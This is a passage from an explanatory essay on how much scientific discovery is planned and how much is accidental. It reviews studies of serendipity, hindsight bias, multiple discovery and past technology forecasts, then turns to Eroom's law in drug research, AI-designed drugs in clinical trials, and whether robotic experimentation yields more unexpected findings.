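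The two studies disagree mainly because they covered different periods. Hindsight covered roughly the 20 years after the Second World War. TRACES went back about 50 years and found that research without a mission was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation, which is mostly outside Hindsight's range. For example, MRI scanners became widely useful in the early 1980s, so a study limited to the previous 20 years would include Lauterbur and Mansfield but leave out the physicists who detected magnetic resonance in 1946. Each study also chose its own examples, and the weapons in Hindsight were more likely to come from military engineering than the contraceptive in TRACES.

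Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps tried a more careful version for medicine in 1976. They asked doctors to choose the ten most important recent advances in treating heart and lung disease, then worked with specialists to pick out 529 articles that had been essential to those advances. In 41% of the articles, the research had no clinical aim. They applied a strict test, counting an article as clinical if it even briefly mentioned an interest in diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. But their choice of key articles relied heavily on judgement, and in 2003 Jonathan Grant and colleagues concluded that the method was neither repeatable nor reliable. When Grant's team used citations to trace advances in the care of newborn babies, they found that only between 2% and 21% of the underlying research was basic.

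All three studies classified research by its aim, so they are evidence about what kinds of research to fund, and only indirectly about foresight.

### Why the shares cannot be averaged

Averaging these percentages would not show that perhaps a third of science is unplanned, because the studies count different things. Penicillin is one of the 84 drugs in the 2012 count, and with its derivatives it accounts for 22 of the 347. In Krauss's sample it is a single discovery among more than 750. In a laboratory notebook, Fleming's plate would be one odd result among hundreds. None of the studies gives penicillin more weight than a travel-sickness pill, and because the studies overlap, an average would count some events several times.

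None of these counts measures foresight directly either. Doing so would mean taking a fair sample of advances and searching the earlier literature for predictions of each one. Schindler comes closest, but he leaves out predictions that the discoverers did not use.

| Study | What it counts | What it treats as unplanned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues | 1,437 drugs | A recorded story of chance and insight | 5.8%, or 24.1% with derivatives |
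| *Predictable serendipity* | More than 750 major discoveries | A reported serendipitous moment | About 17% |
| Schindler | 33 Nobel-winning discoveries in physics | Observation not guided by a prediction | 58% |
| Campanario | 205 commentaries on highly cited papers | The author mentions serendipity | 8.3% |
| Dunbar | Results in a few laboratories | The researchers did not expect the result | Over 50% |
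| Aslan and colleagues | 1.25 million pairs of grants and papers | The paper has a category the grant lacks | 70%, or 58% after merging |
| Azoulay and colleagues | Patents resulting from NIH funding | The patent is for another disease | About 50% |
| Project Hindsight | 710 events behind 20 weapons systems | Undirected science | 0.3% |
| TRACES | 341 events behind five innovations | Research with no practical mission | About 70% |
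| Comroe and Dripps | 529 articles behind ten medical advances | Research with no stated clinical interest | 41% |

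## How far the stories can be trusted

Many of these counts depend on what people chose to record about how a discovery happened. Popular writers tend to add accidents, because accidents make good stories. Two examples are the claims that chemotherapy began with the Bari raid and that Pasteur forgot a culture over the summer. Scientists tend to leave accidents out of their papers, because they have to present the evidence in a logical order, which is often not the order in which things happened. The biologist Peter Medawar complained in 1963 that papers misrepresent the thinking behind the work.

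Survey data give some idea of how often scientists leave chance out of their accounts. Ross and colleagues cite a 2016 survey of more than 3,000 researchers that put the rate of serendipity at 17%. That is about twice the rate Campanario found in commentaries whose writers had not been asked about chance. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

### The dog and the flies

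Both distortions appear in one famous case. In Strasbourg in 1889, Oskar Minkowski removed a dog's pancreas and the dog developed diabetes, which showed doctors that the pancreas controls blood sugar. In the popular version, the sugar in the dog's urine was discovered because flies gathered on it. An article from RAPS, a society for specialists in drug regulation, notes that Minkowski denied this. It calls his denial unsurprising because scientists find it unsettling to admit that a discovery was purely accidental. That reasoning would discount any scientist's denial of such a story, even an accurate one.

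In Minkowski's own, simpler explanation, he tested the dog's urine for sugar because the dog was housetrained but kept urinating on the laboratory floor, and doctors knew frequent urination as a sign of diabetes. According to Distillations, he had removed the pancreas to study how the body absorbs fat, and the diabetes surprised him. Pawnik's *A professor from Wrocław who paved the way* says instead that he operated to show that the dog would become diabetic, and that it did so "as predicted".

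The answers to the four questions are the same whether or not the story about the flies is true, because Minkowski was looking for something else. A few doctors had already suspected a link between the pancreas and diabetes after finding damaged pancreases in people who had died of the disease, so the finding was partly foreseen, though not by Minkowski.

### Hindsight bias

Even an honest witness can misjudge how predictable a discovery was because of hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was more predictable than it was.

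The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this bias in 1975. He gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, which few of them knew anything about. One group read only the background. Fischhoff told each of four other groups that a different ending had happened. Everyone then estimated, from the background alone, how likely each ending had been. People who had been told no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told the British had won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory the figures were 21% and 38%, so a false ending had a similar effect. In another experiment he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and they still could not ignore it.

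People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. After the visits, they asked the students to recall their answers. For events they believed had happened, about three quarters of the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. In 1977 Fischhoff and Paul Slovic found a similar effect with scientific experiments. People who knew a result were more confident that it would happen again than people who only imagined getting it.

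In 1950, drowsiness in patients taking antihistamines was a nuisance, and reports of it were mixed in with thousands of others about drugs that never became useful in psychiatry. Those reports can easily look like an obvious clue to someone who knows that chlorpromazine treats psychosis.

Requiring a written prediction removes part of the bias, but anyone who searches old literature already knowing the answer will tend to find something that resembles it. Weir Mitchell's recommendation of lithium bromide in the 1870s is on record, but so are his contemporaries' recommendations of many other remedies for mental illness. Nobody would have had much reason to pick out lithium bromide without knowing about Cade.

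### The failures nobody remembers

Failed plans and accidents that led nowhere both tend to disappear from history. Gizmodo reviewed a list of the leading discoveries of 2005 a decade later. The top-ranked stem cell research had turned out to be fraudulent, and only two of the 16 medical discoveries had led to a drug or a hospital procedure.

Failed plans usually leave grant applications, trial records and sometimes papers like GSK's, but nobody records the contaminated dishes that researchers threw away. It is therefore especially hard to say how often an accident leads to an advance. Forgotten failures of either kind do not directly change the share of advances that were surprises, because that share includes only successes. They matter when a funder wants to know which kind of research is more likely to succeed.

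### Discoveries made more than once

Some evidence does not depend on anyone's account of how a discovery happened. If several people made the same discovery independently, no single accident can have been essential to it.

In 1961 Robert Merton argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 examples, of which 179 involved two discoverers, 51 involved three, 17 involved four and 17 involved five or more. The physicist Lord Kelvin alone acknowledged at least 32 cases in which somebody else had also made one of his discoveries. Merton added that many apparently single discoveries would have been multiple if rivals had not dropped their work on hearing they had been beaten.

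Merton's list has no denominator, because he started from discoveries already known to be multiple. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed in 1963 why this matters. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples. The Poisson distribution, which Harwit also used, gives the expected number of apples that exactly *k* people reach for as 1,000 × e^−1/*k*!:

| People reaching for the same apple | Expected apples | Merton's multiples |
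|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Unknown |
| One | 368 | Not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five or more | 4 | 17 |

The model fits most of Merton's figures well. But in the model, more than a third of possible discoveries are never made, so the same pattern could arise even if many discoveries were never made in reality.

It can also be hard to decide whether two discoveries are the same, as with Damadian's and Lauterbur's proposals for magnetic resonance scanning. In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) use statistics to find such pairs, searching for the papers that later research uses in the most similar way. A method like this could eventually supply the missing denominator, at least for recent science.

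The philosopher of biology Pievani, in *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?*, objects that multiple discoveries also involve luck. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both depended on chance opportunities during their travels to arrive at natural selection. But if two different sets of chances led to the same theory, neither set was necessary. A better objection here is that several people can be surprised by the same thing, so multiple discovery is evidence that an advance would have come anyway, but not evidence that anybody foresaw it.

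### Forecasts made in advance

Forecasts are better evidence of foresight, because hindsight cannot alter what people wrote at the time. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, questioned 82 experts in six panels about the next 50 years. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately so that a persuasive speaker cannot sway the group. The scientific panel's forecasts took shape in four rounds:

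1. The experts named inventions and breakthroughs that were urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. This gave 49 items.
2. They estimated the probability of each item in successive periods. From these answers Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each expert thought the item had an even chance.
3. They showed the experts the range of answers, and asked those who disagreed with the majority for their reasons.
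4. They passed on the reasons, reworded unclear items and asked again.

The final list had 31 breakthroughs. The experts gave an even chance that by 2000 doctors could correct some hereditary defects by modifying genes, and in that year doctors in Paris reported the first clear success of gene therapy. The experts also expected fusion power by 1986, but there is still no fusion power station. Gordon and Helmer combined the forecasts of all six panels to describe a world that would have a permanent base on the Moon by 1984 and would have landed people on Mars by 2000. They expected a world population of 5.1 billion in 2000, which was about a billion too low.

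Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, credits the survey with anticipating artificial organs and automatic translation. She also says that one panellist predicted controlling gravity and lifting enemy troops off the ground, which is a better story than the one in the written record. In the 1964 report, the whole panel's median date for gravity control is 2063, and Gordon and Helmer themselves suggested lifting troops as a military use.

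A longer list came from Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, who in 1967 named 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% counted as accurate, meaning their average rating was in the top two categories. The best forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the use of computers throughout business, while the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. The futurist Hines later scored the list himself and judged 49% of the forecasts accurate and another quarter close.

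About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communications were right, but in each other field fewer than half were. The economist Kay likewise thinks that someone extrapolating from 1966 would have expected too much change almost everywhere except in electronics. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind their list. Muehlhauser reads this as extreme overconfidence, but he admits that their wording is ambiguous and that nobody asked other experts at the time how likely the same innovations were.

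Earlier forecasters did no better. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) found that fewer than half of the American predictions he studied had come true or were coming true, and that experts did barely better than non-experts. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This fits cases like nuclear magnetic resonance, whose discovery was easier to foresee than its use.

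### Two different ways to miss

People forecast hibernation, which was not achieved, and failed to forecast some advances that were. In a selection discussed in *Welcome to the Future*, the writer Arthur C. Clarke similarly separated expected inventions, such as flying machines, submarines, immortality and invisibility, from unexpected ones, such as X-rays.

Albright's 45% is the share of forecasts that came true, not the share of advances that were forecast. The 45 successful forecasts would cover three quarters of the comparable advances made from 1967 to 2000 if there were 60 of them, but only a tenth if there were 450. Nobody has an agreed list of such advances, so we can't work out from the hit rate what share was foreseen.

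Forecasters also miss things that other people foresee. Gordon and Helmer's list of 31 breakthroughs does not include a machine for imaging the inside of the body, although Cormack was publishing his method for CT at the time. They asked for inventions that people needed, which favoured advances with an obvious use. They acknowledged that such a study "cannot hope to uncover the unexpected".

### Signs of a breakthrough in the literature

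A recent alternative to asking experts is to watch where scientists publish. Davis, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of transformative breakthroughs in biomedical research*, report a statistical signal that can appear up to twelve years before a breakthrough. As co-author Kristine Willis explains in *Making Our Own Luck*, they sorted about 18 million biomedical papers into roughly 50,000 topics, then repeated the sorting for each earlier year using only papers available by then, to see what 21 prize-winning breakthroughs had looked like before the prizes. Townson (2026), in *Mirror mirror on the wall, what is the fairest funding call?*, notes that the best sign was a high share of new papers in a topic, and that topics on the way to a breakthrough merged with others more often than usual.

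When the group applied the method to 1994–97, it flagged 18 topics, 17 of which Willis counts as breakthroughs. She counts the other, the painkillers Vioxx and Celebrex, as a false positive because Vioxx caused serious heart problems and its maker withdrew it. The painkillers had won no major award, and neither had one of the 17, a set of questionnaires about the quality of life of people with HIV. The error rate among flagged topics was therefore one in 18, or two in 18 if only prize-winning topics count as breakthroughs. This rate doesn't account for breakthroughs that gave no signal, and Willis accepts that the method may miss some.

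The signal can also appear after the discovery. Jeffrey Friedman's group identified the gene for leptin, a hormone that controls appetite, in 1994, and other work in 1995 established what the hormone did. The signal appeared in data from 1996, 14 years before Friedman shared a Lasker Award. In a reply published by the Good Science Project, Willis cites a technique that uses light to image blood vessels in the eye, with a signal in 2016 and a Lasker Award in 2023. But the award was for the underlying imaging method, which dates from 1991. In such cases the program detects that scientists have recognised a promising discovery. This is useful to a funder, but it does not show that anyone could have predicted the discovery.

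*Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research* (2026) uses similar methods to find topics that will lead to approved drugs. It predicted 80% of the drugs in advance, 65% of them at least eight years before approval. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct, was 0.84. If the 80% is the share of real cases found, then about 88% of the positive predictions were correct, and roughly one flagged topic in eight was a false alarm. But eight years before approval, researchers have often already found the compound or the effect they hope to use.

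### Which way the errors push

These errors do not simply cancel out, because each study has different ones, and nobody has measured them well enough to correct the published figures.

| Source of error | Effect on the estimated share of surprises |
|---|---|
| Storytellers add accidents | Too high |
| Scientists leave accidents out of papers | Too low |
| Hindsight bias | Too low |
| Picking one apt sentence from the old literature | Too low |
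| Treating multiple discovery as proof of foresight | Too low |
| Treating anything absent from a forecast as unforeseen | Too high |
| Forgetting failed plans and fruitless accidents | None directly, but both planning and chance look more productive than they were |

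## Drug research productivity since discovery became planned

New drugs became far more expensive to find over the same decades in which drug research became more planned. The rise in cost is measured from spending and approval figures, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory of how a discovery happened. In the 1950s researchers often found drugs by watching animals and patients. By the 1990s most large companies had moved to target-based discovery, in which they choose a molecule in the body thought to drive a disease and then look for a drug that acts on it. Planning may have driven out the lucky finds that earlier research relied on, but the timing alone doesn't establish this.

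### Eroom's law

In 2012 the industry analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues found that the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion dollars of industry spending on research and development, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, which describes how quickly computer chips improve.

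Halving every nine years means about 6.7 halvings in sixty years, and 2^6.7 is about 100. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars therefore bought roughly a hundredth as many new drugs in 2010 as in 1950, as Scannell also notes in an essay for the OECD. The cost of each drug rose about 8% a year faster than inflation.

Over the same period, the tools of drug research became much cheaper and faster. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites estimates that the number of molecules a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold through the 1980s and 1990s, and that DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s. High-throughput screening, the automated testing of large numbers of compounds, cut the cost of testing a compound collection against a protein tenfold from the mid-1990s. Yet drugs entering clinical trials were more likely to fail than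 in the 1970s.

Nearly all of the fall in new drugs per dollar came from higher spending. Bernard Munos found in 2009 that companies had produced new drugs at a roughly constant rate for 60 years. The ratio counts every drug equally, whether it cures a disease or is the fifth of its kind. Until 1962, American law did not require companies to prove that a drug worked, so the early totals probably include some that didn't.

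The decline seems to have stopped around 2010. The FDA's main drug centre approved 21 new drugs in 2010, 50 in 2024 and 46 in 2025. In 2020 Scannell himself, with Michael Ringel and others, reported that the trend had broken. The consultancy Capgemini claims that the halving continued through 2024, but this is hard to reconcile with the approvals. If the number of drugs approved per inflation-adjusted dollar had kept halving every nine years, it would have fallen to about a third between 2010 and 2024. With 2.4 times as many drugs, spending would have had to grow about sevenfold after inflation, and it only roughly doubled even without adjusting for inflation. However, just over half of the drugs approved in 2024 were for rare diseases, so approvals may have recovered more than the benefit to patients as a whole.

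### Rival explanations

The 2012 paper proposed four main causes:

- The "better than the Beatles" problem: a new drug has to improve on all the good old ones, many of which are now cheap.
- The cautious regulator: safety scandals lead to stricter rules, which governments seldom relax afterwards.
- The tendency to "throw money at it": companies that had profited from research added staff and projects without knowing whether these would pay.
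- The "basic research–brute force" bias: companies overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a drug's chances in patients.

Scannell's group also described a "narrow clinical search", in which companies stopped looking broadly at what an active compound might do and looked only for the effect they had designed it to have. This explanation comes closest to the claim that planning displaced chance discoveries.

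The timing is a problem for that claim, because target-based discovery became dominant only in the 1980s and 1990s. The ratio halved every nine years, so it had already fallen about tenfold by 1980. This kind of planning cannot have caused the first half of the decline, when researchers were still finding drugs much as Kuhn and Berger had.

Regulation fits parts of the record better. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress required companies to show that their drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman later calculated that the number of new drugs a year fell by more than half. The ratio also improved for a few years in the 1990s, when the FDA used new fees from companies to clear a backlog and approved several HIV drugs quickly. But the effects of regulation and lost serendipity are hard to separate, because stricter rules may have reduced lucky finds. Kuhn could ask a company for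 an untested compound and give it to his patients, which a psychiatrist today could not do without a formal trial.

Better existing drugs make a new drug harder to sell and also mean that it needs larger trials. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the difference it has to detect. If an older drug already provides half the new drug's benefit, comparing the two takes about four times as many patients as testing the new drug against placebo. This helps to explain the cost of new heart drugs, but not the long run of failures in Alzheimer's disease, where there was no good older drug to beat.

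Another common explanation is that earlier researchers already made the easy discoveries. Scannell and Bosley object that this argument is circular, because people tend to judge how hard the remaining discoveries are by how much they cost to make.

Planned projects have also had very different results, so planning in general does not explain what went wrong with drug research. Kinase inhibitors for cancer did unusually well in trials, while GSK's antibacterial screens mostly failed to produce even a starting compound.

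### Targets or visible effects?

The main alternative to target-based discovery is phenotypic screening, in which researchers test compounds for a visible effect on cells or animals without first choosing a target. In 2011 David Swinney and Jason Anthony sorted 259 drugs the FDA approved between 1999 and 2008 by how researchers found them. Seventy-five were first-in-class, meaning they worked in a way no earlier drug had. Of these, 25 were biologics, such as antibodies, and 50 were small molecules.

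Phenotypic screening had produced 28 of the 50 small molecules with a new mechanism and target-based discovery 17, even though companies were concentrating on targets by then. Of the 164 drugs that followed an existing mechanism, target-based discovery produced 83 and phenotypic screening 30. That makes sense, because once the first drug of a kind exists, other companies know which target to aim at.

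Phenotypic screening is a planned search, so these figures do not show that chance works better than planning. Researchers state the aim and the use in advance and leave open only how the drug will work, as in the search that led to the tuberculosis drug bedaquiline.

Later counts disagree with this one and with each other. Jörg Eder and two colleagues at Novartis extended the period to 2013 and found 113 first-in-class drugs. They attributed 78 to target-based discovery, including 45 small molecules. Researchers had found another 33 without a target in mind, but 25 of those came from work that started with a compound whose effects were already known. Eder's group counted only the other eight as phenotypic screening, which they defined as testing many compounds for a visible effect. Their result differs partly because of this stricter definition and partly because drugs take so long to develop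 that many target-based projects had not finished by 2008.

In 2023 Arash Sadri reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents and attributed 9.4% of all approved small-molecule drugs to target-based tests. Many of the approved drugs date from before anyone could isolate a target, so the low share is weak evidence of how well the method works now.

None of these studies gives the number of projects that used each method, including those that failed. By Swinney and Anthony's figures, phenotypic screening was the more productive method per project if it accounted for less than 62% of projects, since it produced 28 of 45 drugs. By Eder's strict definition, it produced only 8 of 53, so it was more productive only if it accounted for less than about 15% of projects. Nobody knows the actual share, because companies rarely publish the projects they abandon. It was probably also quite different in the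 1980s, when work on many of these drugs began, than in 2000.

### When a worse test cancels out a bigger search

Scannell and Bosley offer a more general explanation based on predictive validity, which is how well a laboratory or animal test predicts what a drug will do in patients. They measure it as the correlation, ρ, between compounds' scores in the test and their true value in patients. If ρ is 1, the test ranks compounds perfectly, and if it is 0, the test is no better than choosing at random.

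A simplified version of their model shows why this matters so much. Suppose that scores and true values both follow a normal distribution, and measure each in standard deviations above the average compound. A compound's expected true value is then ρ times its score. Testing more compounds raises the best score, but more and more slowly:

| Compounds tested | Expected best score | ρ | Expected true value of the best scorer |
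|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.5 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.5 | 1.93 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.6 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.4 | 1.54 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.3 | 1.46 |

Improving ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 helps as much here as testing ten times as many compounds. If a company buys a robot that tests ten times as many compounds but has to use a simpler test that lowers ρ to 0.4, it ends up slightly worse off. If ρ falls to 0.3, even testing a thousand times as many compounds does not make up for the loss.

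Scannell and Bosley's full model calculates what share of the chosen compounds would succeed. Across much of the range they examined, a change of 0.1 in ρ again affected that share more than a tenfold change in the number tested. Adding more tests is a poor substitute for one good test. In one of their examples, a company using a single test with a correlation of 0.9 must screen 14 candidates for each success, compared with 70 if it uses three tests in a row with correlations of 0.6. An extra test can make decisions worse if it mostly agrees with the first test but not with what happens in patients.

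Scannell and Bosley argue that Eroom's law arises because companies no longer need a good test once it has led to effective drugs for a disease. The companies then move on to diseases for which they have only poor tests, and keep using those because there is nothing better. Scannell and Bosley also suspect that companies were too keen on tests against single purified proteins, which are cheap and fast but often predict little. They attribute the rise in approvals after about 2012 to certain cancers and rare diseases with simple genetic causes, for which single-protein tests work well.

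They present this as a hypothesis, and it is difficult to test because a company would have to give people many compounds, including ones that had done badly in the laboratory, to measure ρ properly. In the model, the number of compounds tested also matters more when the test is already good and successful compounds are extremely rare.

Even so, it explains what was valuable about the chance discoveries of the 1950s. The psychiatrists who found the first antidepressants tested very few compounds, but they tested them on patients, so there was little gap between the test and the disease. When companies replaced observation of patients with automated tests on proteins, they may have lost more in predictive validity than they gained in speed. If so, lucky finds became rarer for the same reason that drugs became more expensive, and companies could recover much of the loss by using better tests.

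### AI-designed drugs in trials

AI has shortened the search for a compound. The company Insilico Medicine used it to choose a protein to target in a disease that scars the lungs, and a molecule that blocks that protein. The protein is called TNIK, and the molecule is now named rentosertib. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the company went from target to a compound ready for preclinical development in about 18 months.

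However, a drug found quickly can still fail. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) reports that the developers of DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, finished their exploratory research in under 12 months, compared with the usual four and a half years. In 2020 it became the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, but its developers dropped it two years later.

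The best-known count of trial results for AI-discovered drugs is Jayatunga and colleagues' *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). It found that 80 to 90% of these drugs succeeded in phase 1, which mainly tests safety, compared with a historical 40 to 65%. About 40% succeeded in phase 2, which gives the first real evidence of benefit. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports the underlying counts as 21 of 24 drugs in phase 1 and four of ten in phase 2.

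Ten drugs are too few to show whether a 40% success rate is an improvement. Jayatunga's group considered 40% typical of the industry, but BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* treats it as an improvement over an industry average of 29%. If the true rate were 29%, a group of ten drugs would still produce four or more successes about a third of the time.

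The phase 1 result is stronger, but it may not be due to AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI projects work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. If AI is the cause, the two rates fit the idea of predictive validity quite well. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, while phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. AI has made it easier to design a good molecule, but there is no sign yet that it is much better at choosing the target.

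Newer data have not changed this picture much. Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues, in *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, counted 117 AI-enabled treatments that had entered human trials by 2026. Sixty had completed phase 1, but only eight phase 2. No AI-discovered drug had FDA approval by mid-November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

| Drug | Disease | What AI contributed | Position in November 2026 |
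|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Part of the molecule's design | Succeeded in phase 3, FDA decision due in early 2027 |
| Rentosertib | Lung scarring | Target and molecule | In phase 3 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Improvements to an antibody | In phase 3 |
| REC-4881 | Inherited bowel polyps | New use for another company's drug | Promising early results |
| BEN-2293 | Eczema | Target and molecule | Failed in phase 2 |
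| VRG50635 | Motor neurone disease | Target | Failed in an early trial |

Zasocitinib has the best results. In its two main trials, about 70% of patients with psoriasis had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on placebo. It also beat deucravacitinib, an approved drug with the same target. But deucravacitinib had already shown that blocking this target treats psoriasis, and IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) traces zasocitinib's design largely to physics-based simulation. The head of research at Nimbus, the company that discovered it, has rejected the label "first AI-approved drug". Its developers foresaw the aim, the route, the finding and the use, so its success is good evidence that planned research can improve a known kind of drug.

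Rentosertib is a better test of whether AI can choose targets, because nobody had linked TNIK to this kind of scarring before, according to one of the drug's lead investigators. In a phase 2 trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20. Only 18 patients took that dose, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years. The phase 3 trial began dosing in September 2026. It will follow about 320 patients in China for a year, with main results due in October 2029.

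## Whether more experiments bring more unexpected discoveries

Robots and AI agents are making many kinds of experiment cheaper, as high-throughput screening did for drug tests. Whether more experiments will also bring more lucky accidents depends on how different the extra experiments are, and on who or what looks at the odd results.

### A simple model

The expected number of unplanned discoveries is roughly *N* × *a* × *r*, where *N* is the number of distinct conditions a laboratory tries, *a* is the chance that each one produces a valuable anomaly, and *r* is the chance that somebody notices the anomaly and follows it up.

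Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 trials a year, all different, and then buys a robot that runs 10,000. One condition in 500 produces a valuable anomaly. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Distinct conditions | Chance of noticing | Discoveries a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the robot | 1,000 | 1 in 4 | 0.5 |
| Robot, equally varied trials | 10,000 | 1 in 4 | 5 |
| Robot, mostly similar trials | 2,000 | 1 in 4 | 1 |
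| Robot, only one outcome recorded | 10,000 | 1 in 20 | 1 |
| Robot, both problems | 2,000 | 1 in 20 | 0.2 |

Either problem alone reduces a tenfold gain to a twofold one. With both, the laboratory makes fewer discoveries than it did before it bought the robot. A minoxidil trial that recorded only blood pressure would have had the second problem and missed the drug's effect on hair growth.

Producing more odd results can reduce the share that researchers follow up. If a lab's staff can follow up 25 odd results a year, and a robot raises the number of odd results from 50 to 500, they can pursue only 5% of them instead of half. This cancels the whole gain unless the staff can pick out the best ones.

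### Volume and breadth

The argument that more experiments bring more unexpected discoveries comes largely from studies of scientists' careers. In *Scientific Creativity*, the psychologist Simonton (2021) scores an idea by multiplying its originality, its usefulness and how surprising its usefulness was, each on a scale from 0 to 1, so a zero on any of the three gives a total of zero. Few ideas do well on all three, so a scientist who wants more good ideas has to risk producing more bad ones. Simonton therefore expects the quality of a scientist's output to rise with its quantity.

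Under a stricter version of this, the equal-odds rule, every paper has on average the same chance of being a hit. Forthmann and Dumas (2022), in *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity*, tested the rule on 50 eminent American neurosurgeons. The number of papers a surgeon had written correlated at 0.61 with total citations, and a simple proportional relationship fitted the data well. But hit rates differed between surgeons, and six had clearly higher rates than the rest. The sample also left out everyone who had published a lot without becoming eminent. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reports that a person's best work falls at a random point in their output, so their most productive years are the most likely to contain it.

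A hit in these studies is a well-cited paper, which may not have surprised anyone. Scientists also usually address a different question in each paper, while a robot may change only the temperature by two degrees from one trial to the next. Scientists' careers therefore can't show whether running many similar experiments leads to more unexpected discoveries.

*Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation* (Fink, Reeves and colleagues, 2016) gives a better idea of how much variety matters. It treats innovation as a search for products that can be made from a set of components, and one of its examples uses 56,498 recipes and their 381 ingredients. A kitchen with a third of the ingredients can make only 597 of the recipes, because each dish needs all of its ingredients. Tripling the number of ingredients therefore multiplies the number of possible dishes by about 95, whereas cooking the same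 597 dishes again adds none.

A component's usefulness also changes as the collection grows. Cayenne appears in more of the recipes than cocoa, but cayenne recipes tend to need more ingredients. With the small kitchen's ingredients, a cook can make roughly 86 of the cocoa recipes (about 1.8%) but only about 40 of the cayenne ones (0.5%). Someone who bought cayenne early would seem lucky later, once the kitchen had more ingredients. Fink and colleagues argue that much apparent serendipity is a delayed benefit of this kind. Mojica's work on CRISPR is consistent with this, because he found no matches between spacers and known DNA until the databases had grown.

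In these data, choosing components for either their immediate or their later usefulness worked better than choosing them in an arbitrary order. But a cook has a recipe book, and Fink and colleagues count every recipe as equally valuable. Researchers don't know in advance which combinations work, and a few of them may account for nearly all of the value.

The best evidence on unusual combinations in research comes from *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023), which covered nearly 20 million biomedical papers, about 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million patents. For each year, Shi and Evans trained a model on earlier work to predict which keywords, and which cited journals, would appear together. They counted a paper as surprising if the model had given its combination a low probability. In biomedicine, papers with the most surprising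 combinations of both keywords and journals were about five times as likely as a random paper to be among the most cited 10% of their year. Papers written for audiences furthest from their authors' own fields were 3.5 times as likely.

These papers were improbable according to a statistical model, and they may have surprised readers, but the researchers may have planned the combinations from the start. The data also include only published work. If most unusual combinations fail and are never published, trying one is much less likely to succeed than the fivefold figure suggests. Nobel-winning papers combined unusual keywords but drew on a more ordinary mix of journals than the average paper.

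### A reshuffled library

Data on careers and citations can't show whether exposure to unfamiliar material leads to better work or whether adventurous scientists seek it out. A change in library rules provided something closer to an experiment. North American research libraries used to shelve most journals alphabetically by title, but those with an organisation's name in the title went under the organisation's name. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* was therefore shelved under A. New rules, which most libraries adopted in 1981 and a few as early as 1979 or as late as 1989, moved it to J. Its readers now walked past different journals, for a reason unrelated to their interests.

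*Serendipity in Science* (Nahm, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues, 2023) compared about 2.4 million papers by 523,511 scientists at 115 universities, written before and after each library's change. After the change, scientists more often cited the new neighbours of journals they used, and less often cited the old neighbours. Their chance of citing a journal they had never cited before rose from about 69% by one to five percentage points. Their use of familiar journals did not change.

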